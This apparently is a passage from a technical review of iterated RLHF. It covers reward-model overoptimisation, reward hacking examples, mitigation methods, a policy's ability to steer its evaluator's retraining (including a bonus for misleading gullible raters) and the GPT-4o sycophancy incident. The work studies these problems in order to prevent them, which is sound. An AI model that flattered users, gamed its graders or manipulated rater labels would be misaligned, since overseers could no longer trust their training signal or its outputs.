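Another way to retain information from earlier rounds is to combine their reward models. The team tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as pooling the data.

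Results also depended on the policy each round started from, and restarting from the original policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover after overoptimising in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had left the policy's outputs with too little variety. Policies that started partway between the previous round's initial and final policies improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

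Restarting the policy each round discards everything the previous policy learned, so only the evaluator retains progress from earlier rounds. This limits how much the policy can improve, but an undesirable behavior learned in round two persists only if the round-three evaluator rewards it.

### Equal averages, different scores

Two sets of scores can have the same average and still disagree about individual answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of scores. They rescaled both sets to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

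$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(r,r') + \mathbb{E}\,k(g,g') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,g)$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the evaluator's scores for two randomly chosen answers, $g$ and $g'$ are gold scores, and the kernel $k$ is 1 for equal numbers and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is zero if the evaluator's scores and the gold scores have the same distribution.

Suppose an evaluator gives five answers a score of 1 and five a score of −1, while the gold model gives nine of them 1/3 and the tenth −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a graph of average scores would show perfect agreement. But the gold model scores one answer far below the rest, and the evaluator gives that answer the same score as four others. With the kernel $k(a,b)=\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$, the squared discrepancy between the two sets of scores is 0.28.

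In the experiment, the discrepancy fell early in each round and then rose again at high divergence, with the fastest rise in the first round. This fits a loop in which the evaluator has learned from the previous policy's outputs, and the new policy first comes to resemble those outputs and then moves beyond them. Even in the later rounds, when the average scores nearly matched, the shapes of the distributions became less alike as training continued.

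The discrepancy can be low even when the evaluator is wrong, because rescaling removes any difference in average or spread and the calculation ignores which answer received which score. If the gold scores were symmetric around zero and the evaluator flipped the sign of each one, the discrepancy would be zero. In the fourth round, evaluators trained only on the newest data consistently had a low discrepancy, although pooling the data produced better policies.

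The levelling off after three rounds also does not show that the loop had reached a stable evaluator. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it, which violates a condition of the convergence theorem for retraining.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. Without reweighting, more comparisons from the starting policy would not correct the reward model's fit to the current policy, so its estimate would be statistically inconsistent. The policy updates depend on the reward model, so its error affects them too.

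The weight of a comparison is the probability of its two answers under the current policy $\pi$, divided by their probability under the starting policy $\pi_1$:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

The weights do not depend on the rater, because people are assumed to choose between two given answers the same way regardless of which policy wrote them. The weighted average loss on the old comparisons then equals, in expectation, the loss on comparisons from the current policy.

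Suppose the starting policy writes brief answers 90% of the time and detailed ones 10% of the time, and training reverses these shares.

| Pair of answers | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brief | 81% | 1/81 | 1% |
| One of each | 18% | 1 | 18% |
| Both detailed | 1% | 81 | 81% |

The weighted shares exactly match those the current policy would produce. But only about ten of the 1,000 old comparisons are between two detailed answers, and these now carry 81% of the weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 15 unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a weight of 81 would take 6,561 (81²) times as many comparisons.

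Weights for real answers are far more extreme, because the probability ratio multiplies up over every token. In their experiments with language models, the team therefore flattened the weights to

$$\left(\frac{P}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P}\right)^{0.001}$$

where $P$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of the pair under the current and starting policies. With this formula no weight can exceed 1.0023. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times rarer still gets a weight of 0.90, so in practice the evaluator treats most old comparisons almost equally.

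The full procedure raised the policies' win rate, which is how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model rated their answers above reference answers. A 1-billion-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts won 62.9% of comparisons after standard training and 73.6% after three stages of refitting, averaged over three seeds. Five other combinations of model and task, with one seed each, gained between 3 and 28 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Refitting added about a fifth to the training time. In a longer run, the fifth stage improved on the fourth by only half a percentage point.

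It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights, because the team also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a test with one seed, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the reference point alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Varying the exponent between 0.001 and 0.03 produced no clear trend. The team reports no run that refitted the evaluator with equal weights. Even if trained on the same data, a second reward model might make different mistakes from the first, so switching to it could by itself interrupt the policy's exploitation of the first one's errors.

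Results on a small artificial problem support the principle more clearly. Here the team used exact weights and an evaluator with only four hidden units, too few to represent the true reward. Ordinary training stalled, but three stages of reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible reward.

The method also requires the probability that the original policy gave to each stored answer. Developers can calculate this if their own model generated the answers, but usually not if the answers came from other companies' models. If the original policy never produced a certain kind of answer, there are no old comparisons involving it to reweight.

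### Retraining on known exploits

Developers who have seen how a policy games the evaluator can build training data against those tricks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a model that acts as a mental-health counsellor. Its reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising during training, but the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 late in the run. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

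The team identified 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a reply that had none of them with one that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the new policy's exploits differed from the old ones.

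This was a single retraining, and the new comparisons did not come from psychologists. The preferred replies also had to score in roughly the top quarter under the old reward model, so some of its errors could have carried over to the new one. The result is still a reason not to judge a retrained evaluator by whether the known tricks have stopped working. Accuracy on a fixed test set was not a reliable guide either, as it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after.

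Baldo and colleagues had better results when they corrected the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model examined 32 recent outputs and could write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model checked each new output against the current list of penalties, and each match reduced the reward by half a point. With these penalties, the counselling score averaged 3.84 late in training, higher than the peak without them. The method reacts only after a habit has appeared in several outputs, so the policy always has some time to gain reward from a new one.

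### Rewriting the grader's instructions

If the evaluator is a language model that follows a rubric, developers can update it by changing the rubric instead of retraining it. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Policy Optimization, a method in which a second language model revises the rubric at regular intervals. This second model receives the current rubric and a sample of prompts and answers with the evaluator's scores. It looks for scoring mistakes and loopholes, proposes a revised rubric for each sampled answer, and merges the proposals into one. The evaluator uses the merged rubric until the next revision.

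The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write essays and revised the rubric 40 times in one run. GPT-4o then compared essays from policies trained in different ways, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Ratings can be compared only within a column.

| Rubric | 32-billion-parameter grader | 72-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| No training on scores | 794 | 889 |
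| Fixed, simple | 984 | 1,111 |
| Fixed, from experts | 1,084 | 706 |
| Fixed, tuned by software in advance | 970 | 1,050 |
| Revised during training | 1,168 | 1,244 |

In the last column, the lead of 133 points over the simple rubric corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The 706 reflects severe reward hacking, in which the policy often wrote only a title and the grader, using the experts' rubric, often gave it 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repetitions failed in the same way.

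Policies trained with revised rubrics also sometimes wrote only a title, a very short essay, or an answer in Chinese. The second model detected these outputs and changed the rubric. Policies could therefore still game the rubric, but revision kept each exploit from being rewarded for long.

The same 1,000 essays scored lower under later rubrics than under earlier ones. Kim and colleagues think the later rubrics detected subtler flaws. They may be right, but the later rubrics could be harsher without being more accurate, and the comparison includes no human scores. It does show that a policy's scores from different stages of training are not comparable. The number of points available also grew as the rubric gained criteria. Training used the raw total, so any KL penalty became weaker relative to the reward, which may explain part of the improvement.

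The results also depend on the choice of judge. On a summarisation task, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with a rubric it had helped to tune, but summaries from the policy trained with revised rubrics overlapped more with human-written ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own criteria.

A low score may mean a bad answer or a bad rubric, so a revision can also target the wrong component. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) addresses this by having a model sort recent cases into failures on fair tasks, faults in the generated task or rubric, and successes. Another model uses these labels to rewrite the instructions for generating tasks and rubrics.

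### Training both models together

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update the reward model at every step of the policy's training. The policy solves mathematics problems, and the reward model is given a reference solution along with the policy's answer. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to a problem and learns from the reward model's scores. A rule-based program then picks an answer that it marks as correct, and a language model rewrites that answer to end in a wrong result. The reward model trains on the original and rewritten answers as a pair, with the same loss as for human comparisons.

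On a benchmark of mathematical answers, 96% of those the program accepted were correct, which makes it a good source of positive examples. However, it accepted only 63% of all correct answers, often because it could not parse an unusual format. The reward model then scores all answers, including correct ones that the program would reject.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. For the fixed reward model with Qwen, Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9%, but the five individual scores average 29.2%.

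| Source of reward | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

When the reward model was fixed, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps, while its reward rose to nearly 1, the maximum. When the reward model was updated, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. Yet the two reward models had similar accuracy on the benchmark. The fixed one scored 89.4%, and the updated one stayed within half a point of 89.7%. This fits Razin and colleagues' warning about fixed benchmarks, which *EvoRS* (2026) repeats.

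Continual updating prevented the collapse but beat the rule-based program by only half a point. The method also relies on that program for correct labels, so it works best on tasks where developers least need a learned evaluator, and nobody could write a similar program for essays or counselling.

Other systems correct the evaluator using different signals. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has a reward model score the evidence that a policy extracts from long documents, then fine-tunes the reward model on the judgments that agree with the final outcome. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a rubric generator by reinforcement learning alongside the policy. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a rubric generator is rewarded when its criteria lead a small,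 fixed judge to rank two answers correctly. Both answers come from the policy, and no person labels them. If the method for deciding which answer is better has a systematic error, the rubric generator will learn that error.

### When the evaluator can no longer tell the difference

In adversarial training, the evaluator learns only to distinguish the policy's outputs from real examples, such as answers written by people. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this method in 2014, mainly to generate images. The evaluator, called a discriminator, receives equal numbers of real and generated outputs and estimates the probability that each one is real. The policy is trained to raise that probability for its own outputs, and the discriminator is repeatedly retrained on the policy's latest outputs.

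Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an output among the real examples and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the policy. Among all the copies of $y$ that the discriminator sees, the share that is real is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)}$$

so this is the most accurate score it can give. Suppose 70% of human answers are detailed and the rest are brief.

| Policy's share of detailed answers | Correct score for detailed answers | Correct score for brief answers |
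|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 41% | 100% |

A policy that writes too few or too many detailed answers gains by correcting the proportion. When 70% of its answers are detailed, it gains nothing by changing. In general, once the policy's distribution matches the real one, the correct score for every output is one half. The discriminator is then perfectly calibrated, since half of its inputs are real, but it scores all outputs equally and so gives the policy no reason to prefer one over another.

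The refitted length grader was in the same position, since it gave every padded essay a 60% chance of being good. An ideal discriminator, however, reaches this point only after the policy has learned everything it can from the real examples. A limited discriminator may reach it much sooner. If it measures only length, it will give every output a score of one half as soon as the policy's answers have the same lengths as the human ones, however bad they are. Even an ideal discriminator can only bring the policy up to the standard of its examples, so if 70% of the human answers are good, 70% of the policy's will be too.

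Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In a simple version of the contest, the policy adjusts a number $a$ to lower the product $ab$ while the discriminator adjusts $b$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $a = b = 0$. If both take gradient steps at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, the point $(a, b)$ circles the equilibrium, and its distance from it grows by about 0.5% with each step.

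A reward model has a more stable target, so an accurate one can keep distinguishing good answers from bad ones. But if the policy's answers become almost equally good, the correct prediction for a pair of them approaches 50%, and new comparisons add little information. Wolf and colleagues pooled old comparisons, which keeps worse answers in the evaluator's training data. Cooper does something similar by creating a wrong answer for each correct one it selects, so the reward model is still trained on mistakes that the policy has stopped making.

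## How a policy's outputs can steer the evaluator's retraining

In iterated RLHF, a policy's answers in one round become training data for the next evaluator, so the policy could raise its later scores by influencing what the evaluator learns. People already influence algorithms this way. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together until the pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, then logged back on.

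Ordinary policy training treats the evaluator as fixed, so it gives the policy no credit for its effects on the evaluator's retraining. Gauthier and colleagues derive the reward that a policy would maximise if training took the next retraining of the evaluator into account. They conclude that taking it into account would make the policy better, and that iterated RLHF can fail because it does not do so.

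### A game in which the policy moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) responds to it. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader. In this section $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the evaluator's. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the usual KL-penalised objective and $L(\theta,\phi)$ the evaluator's average loss on the policy's outputs. The game is

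$$\max_\theta\; F(\theta) = J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

so the policy's score comes from an evaluator already refitted to that policy's outputs.

Zrnic and colleagues show that the order of play depends on who adapts faster. If a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter adapts to each new kind of email long before the next one arrives. The spammers therefore do best by anticipating its reaction, which makes them the leaders. If the filter instead stays the same for months, it leads. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also has the evaluator's side lead. The provider of the reward model moves first and, anticipating the policy's response, may choose a reward that differs from the user's real preferences. Frankel and Kartik's committed lender does much the same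 with credit scores.

Gauthier and colleagues' order suits a system in which developers refit the evaluator almost completely between small policy updates. But in iterated RLHF, developers often make thousands of policy updates between refits.

### The steering term

The derivation asks how a small change in the policy affects $F$.

1. The change affects $F$ directly, through the outputs that the policy produces, and indirectly, through the refitted evaluator. By the chain rule,

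$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}$$

2. To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, start with a single output. Give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the evaluator's training data and refit. At the old minimum the gradient of the loss was zero. The extra weight adds $\epsilon\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that output, and the parameters move until the total is zero again. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, they move at the rate

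$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y)$$

Statisticians call this the influence function. The gradient determines the direction in which training on the output alone would move the parameters, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as they move.

3. A change in the policy alters the weights of all outputs at once. The weight of each output changes in proportion to $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so

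$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\big[I(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

4. The evaluator's parameters enter $J$ only through the scores. Hence $\nabla_\phi J$ is $\bar g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)]$, the direction that raises the average score fastest.

5. The usual gradient, leaving aside the KL penalty, is $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. The steering term has the same form, with $\bar g\cdot I(x,y)$ in place of the score. Adding them gives the effective reward

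$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \bar g\cdot I(x,y)$$

An output's effective reward has two parts. The first is the score the evaluator gives it. The second is the rate at which adding copies of that output to the training data would raise the policy's average score once the evaluator is retrained.

The length grader makes a convenient test. On the original essays it gives long essays 0.8 and short ones 0.4. If developers fit it by squared error, and true quality is 1 for a good essay and 0 for a bad one, the formula gives these values:

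| Essay | Score | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and good | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Long and bad | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Short and good | 0.4 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Short and bad | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Padding a bad essay raises its score from 0.4 to 0.8 but leaves its effective reward at 0. Training a policy on the effective reward would therefore not encourage padding, even though the grader still measures only length.

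Suppose an evaluator adds a freely adjustable constant to its scores, as many neural networks do. If developers fully refit it by squared error to the true quality of the current policy's outputs, its average score will match their average true quality, because otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the error. The policy can then raise its average score after refitting only by raising average true quality. Refitting to pairwise comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because they leave the constant undetermined.

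### A correction that developers can compute

Nobody can invert $H$ for a network with billions of parameters, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify the steering term. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix, the average gradient $\bar g$ with the output's own gradient, and the fully refitted parameters with the current ones. The result measures how much one training step on an output would change that output's own score. With squared error and true quality $q$, it is

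$$-\big(r(x,y)-q(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The policy trains on the score plus $\gamma$ times the correction. The squared length of the gradient can't be negative, so the correction lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones. For example, if $\gamma$ times the squared length is 0.5, an output with a score of 5 and a true quality of 3 gets a corrected score of 4, and so does an output with a score of 3 and a true quality of 5. If the product is 1, the corrected scores equal true quality, and above 1 they overshoot it.

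For pairwise comparisons, the evaluator's overconfidence replaces $r-q$, where overconfidence is the predicted probability that an answer beats a reference answer minus the actual probability.

Both versions need an oracle that gives the true quality of every output under consideration. A developer with such an oracle could train the policy on it directly, so the method's practical value depends on a version that estimates the error. Gauthier and colleagues call this version the lookahead correction. It compares the evaluator before and after its latest update, and treats an answer as overrated if the update reduced that answer's lead over the reference answer.

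### Accurate scores and falling quality

Without the steering term, the policy moves to where the evaluator overrates outputs most, and retraining on those outputs reinforces the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse". Honest labels lower the scores of overrated outputs, so reinforcement can't mean that each of these outputs becomes more overrated. The paper's appendix describes a subtler process, in which the policy has already moved to another poorly calibrated region by the time retraining corrects the first.

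They also prove that training can settle at a bad equilibrium where the evaluator correctly scores every answer it is given. In a one-dimensional version, let $y$ be the amount of detail in an answer, and let true quality be $4y-y^2$, which peaks at 4 when $y=2$. The evaluator can only multiply detail by a weight $w$, so its score is $wy$. The policy maximises $wy-0.05y^2$, where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so it chooses $y=10w$.

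At $w=0.1$ and $y=1$, true quality is 3 but the score is only 0.1, so retraining on accurate labels raises $w$ and the policy adds detail. True quality rises to 4 and then falls. If the evaluator's updates are small, the process settles near $w=0.36$ and $y=3.6$, where the score and true quality are both 1.3. The evaluator now scores the current output correctly, but it still rewards extra detail when less would be better.

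After the refit, a policy's score equals its true quality. A policy that accounted for this would maximise $4y-y^2-0.05y^2$ and choose $y=1.9$, with a quality of 3.99.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* remarks in its appendix that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimised. In this example the evaluator is stable and its scores match the truth, yet training has pushed the policy far past the point where quality peaks.

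### A simulation in ten dimensions

In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, each output is a list of ten numbers. True quality is 10 at one point and falls off around it, to 8.2 at a distance of 1 and 1.7 at a distance of 3. The evaluator is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and contributes five new outputs, labelled with their exact true quality. The evaluator then trains on the 50 most recent of these outputs.

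The policy converged to the best point with the oracle-based correction, but without it the policy approached that point and then drifted away. The experiment gave the same pattern when repeated with five random seeds.

The corrected policy had more information, however. Its objective included the true quality of every output it tried, while the uncorrected policy learned about true quality only through the evaluator. A second simulation, with a linear evaluator and outputs of 50 numbers, shows how much this can matter. There $\gamma$ was 0.1 and the squared gradient length at the best point was 12, so near that point the corrected reward was

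$$r - 1.2\,(r-q) = 1.2\,q - 0.2\,r$$

which is mostly true quality. A fairer test is a cruder penalty from an earlier version of the work, which drops $r-q$ and penalises any output whose score is sensitive to the evaluator's parameters. It needs no oracle. In the ten-dimensional simulation it also did better than standard training, though by less than the oracle-based correction.

In further runs, the collapse was worse when the evaluator had too little capacity to represent true quality, and keeping enough training data substantially improved the policy.

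The derivation assumes that the evaluator's loss is strongly convex, so that a refit has a single solution and $H$ is invertible. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in a training run, and it failed at every one. They also compared the policy updates from the simplified correction with those from the formula containing $H^{-1}$. The average cosine similarity was 0.956, where 1 means an identical direction. This suggests that replacing $H$ with the identity did little harm in this simulation. But without convexity, the original formula may not predict what a refit would do, so agreement with it is limited evidence that the simplification is sound.

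### A test with a small language model

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta, as the policy. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. The training program picked the answer with the highest corrected or uncorrected score and adjusted the policy to make that answer more likely. The evaluator then learned from a comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer.

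Afterwards, the models answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers that weren't labeled with the model that wrote them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-based correction against none | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against none | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
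| Oracle-based against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle-based result is too large to attribute to chance in the judging. The lookahead result is borderline, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.06 over all questions combined. It is also smaller than one might expect, given that the lookahead estimate of the direction of the evaluator's error matched the oracle's 93% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three models.

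The choice of oracle makes the main result hard to interpret. True quality was defined as the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct assigned to an answer. This measures how predictable the text is to that model, and a common misconception may score highly. The policy also started from the same model, so the oracle-based correction rewarded answers to which the starting policy assigned high probability. The correction may therefore have worked partly by limiting drift from the starting policy, as a KL penalty does. A comparison with the untrained starting model would help separate this effect from a real improvement in quality.

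Caution may also explain some of the wins by the model trained with the oracle-based correction. In five of the ten published examples, it said that it had no information or could not help. The judge's instructions were to punish confident false statements, which favours a refusal over a wrong answer. In one of these five examples, about whether vaccines alter DNA, the uncorrected model had answered correctly.

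The evaluator could also change less than in ordinary RLHF, because only its final layer was trained, on top of a frozen language model. The test therefore gives little evidence about how a policy might steer a whole network. Each method had one training run, on a laptop. An earlier version of the paper used a larger judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and reported a 56.6% win rate for the oracle-based correction, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

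### Foresight when labels can be wrong

The case for foresight depends on accurate labels. If raters give an output the rating $v$ instead of its true quality $q$, the evaluator learns from $v$, so $v$ replaces $q$ throughout the derivation. With a freely adjustable constant, the effective reward then becomes $v$.

An honest answer might have a true quality of 5, and both the raters and the evaluator would score it 5. A misleading answer might have a true quality of 3 and a current score of 3, but would persuade raters to give it 8. Ordinary training favours the honest answer, at least until the evaluator has learned from ratings of misleading ones. With the steering term, the misleading answer has an effective reward of 8 from the start, because producing it would teach the evaluator to score such answers highly. Gauthier and colleagues note that outputs receive a bonus if they push the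 evaluator towards overrating them. That bonus has little effect with honest labels and a squared-error refit, but it rewards deception when raters are gullible. The lookahead correction has the same weakness, since it infers the evaluator's errors from how the latest labels changed it.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the danger that an agent will steer what it learns about its reward when it acts on that reward while still learning it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Achieving the goal earns a reward of 10 if it is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor.

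- If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.
- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. This learning process is riggable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the choice of parent does not change the expected goal, which makes the process unriggable. But the answer still depends on whom the child asks.

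An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess and rewards it for that side's victory. If the agent can swap the rewards before the toss, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins, each reward remains equally likely and the process is unriggable. The agent would still swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

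An evaluator with limited capacity is riggable even with honest labels. For example, a policy that pads its outputs changes what the length grader learns. In the squared-error case, honest labels make this harmless because the policy can't gain from it on average. If outputs can mislead raters, the policy can influence the labels to its advantage, like the child who gets the answer they want by choosing which parent to ask.

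Zrnic and colleagues' results support foresight under similar conditions. When a decision-maker uses logistic regression and people can change their features but not their true labels, both sides do better if the people lead and the decision-maker follows.

*MONA* (2025) gives the opposite advice. It trains an agent only on the immediate reward for each action, so the agent has no incentive to set up a reward several steps ahead. To keep the agent useful, the reward includes an overseer's judgment of whether the action is a good step towards the longer-term goal. MONA's steps occur within a task, whereas Gauthier and colleagues look ahead to the next refit, but the risk is similar because a policy that gains from its effect on later rewards will gain from bad effects as well as good ones. Foresight should help when raters can reliably judge the policy's outputs, but ignoring the next refit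 seems safer when they can't.

As with forecasters, developers could introduce foresight by accident if they choose training settings by the scores that policies earn after a refit.

### Why retraining helped in one experiment and not in the other

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the evaluator narrowed the gap between its scores and the gold model's, and raised the gold score. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, which differed from that experiment in several ways, the standard policy drifted away from the best output despite thousands of evaluator updates.

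| | Gauthier and colleagues' simulation | Wolf and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's training data | 50 most recent outputs | 1,000 new comparisons a round, or all so far |
| Policy steps per round | 15 | 6,000 |
| Rounds | 4,000 | 4 |
| Policy at the start of a round | Continues from the last round | Restarts from the original, in the best runs |

Limited capacity probably contributes to the drift, as Gauthier and colleagues' tests indicate, but it can't explain the whole difference. Retraining helped even with Wolf and colleagues' smallest evaluators, which had a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model.

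The small buffer is a more convincing explanation. Its 50 outputs come from the last ten iterations of one slowly moving policy. The standard deviation of the random variation in each of the ten numbers shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, so late in training the outputs are almost identical. Such data can correct the overall level of the evaluator's scores but provide little information about which changes would improve the outputs. A thousand pairs of answers to different prompts vary much more, which may be why Wolf and colleagues saw improvement even when they used only the newest comparisons. The gap closed even faster when they pooled all the data.

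Restarting the policy may matter as much as the data. When Wolf and colleagues let policies continue from the previous round, as Gauthier and colleagues do, the policies did not recover from overoptimisation. Gauthier and colleagues' result therefore agrees with part of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but neither study varied the buffer and the restarts together.

Pooling also affects whether the policy or the reward model is better treated as the leader in the game between them. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) derives a training method for each case. When the policy leads, the reward model trains almost to convergence on the current policy's data. When the reward model leads, it changes gradually and learns from the whole history of data. Wolf and colleagues' most successful set-up, with pooled data and thousands of policy steps per round, is closer to the second case, so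 an analysis that makes the policy the leader may not describe it well.

Keeping old data also weakens the argument for foresight. Suppose the length grader trains on the 100 original essays together with 100 padded ones. Of the 150 long essays in this set, 100 are good, so the grader gives long essays 67%, while short ones stay at 40%. Keeping the short essays prevents the cycle in which the grader loses the evidence that they were worse. But only 60% of the padded essays are good, so the policy's average score of 67% is 7 points above its true quality. Without padding, its average score would have been 60%. So even a policy that anticipated the refit would gain by padding, though the gain would shrink as padded essays accumulated in the training data.

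## Observations of deployed systems and public leaderboards

Companies can't look up the true quality of their deployed systems' outputs the way researchers can in a simulation. Disclosures of failures in these systems involve real users and consequences, but most come from the company that made the mistake, and few compare the faulty system with one trained differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

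On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that several reward signals score each answer during training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Nobody had yet rated the new answers that the policy wrote during training, so a learned evaluator probably predicted the ratings, although OpenAI doesn't describe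 one.

A small change in the weight on predicted user ratings can greatly change how often a policy flatters users. Suppose flattery lowers the main score by 0.3 points and raises the predicted rating by 0.5. Flattery then lowers the total score by 0.05 points if the rating has a weight of 0.5, and raises it by 0.05 if the weight is 0.7. If 10% of the starting policy's answers are flattering and $\beta$, the coefficient of the divergence penalty, is 0.02, the optimal policy flatters users in 1% of its answers at the lower weight and 58% at the higher one.

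OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company reported no training run without the ratings signal.

OpenAI's standard tests mostly gave good results before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it would miss much the same problems as the added reward. A policy trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good.

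OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend after the release and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that bad behaviour could block a release even when user trials looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

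The ratings were an inaccurate measure of quality even before any policy trained on them, because users sometimes preferred agreeable answers. Training made the error matter by making such answers common. Refitting the evaluator to fresh ratings might not have helped, since users in the trial seemed to approve of the new answers.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

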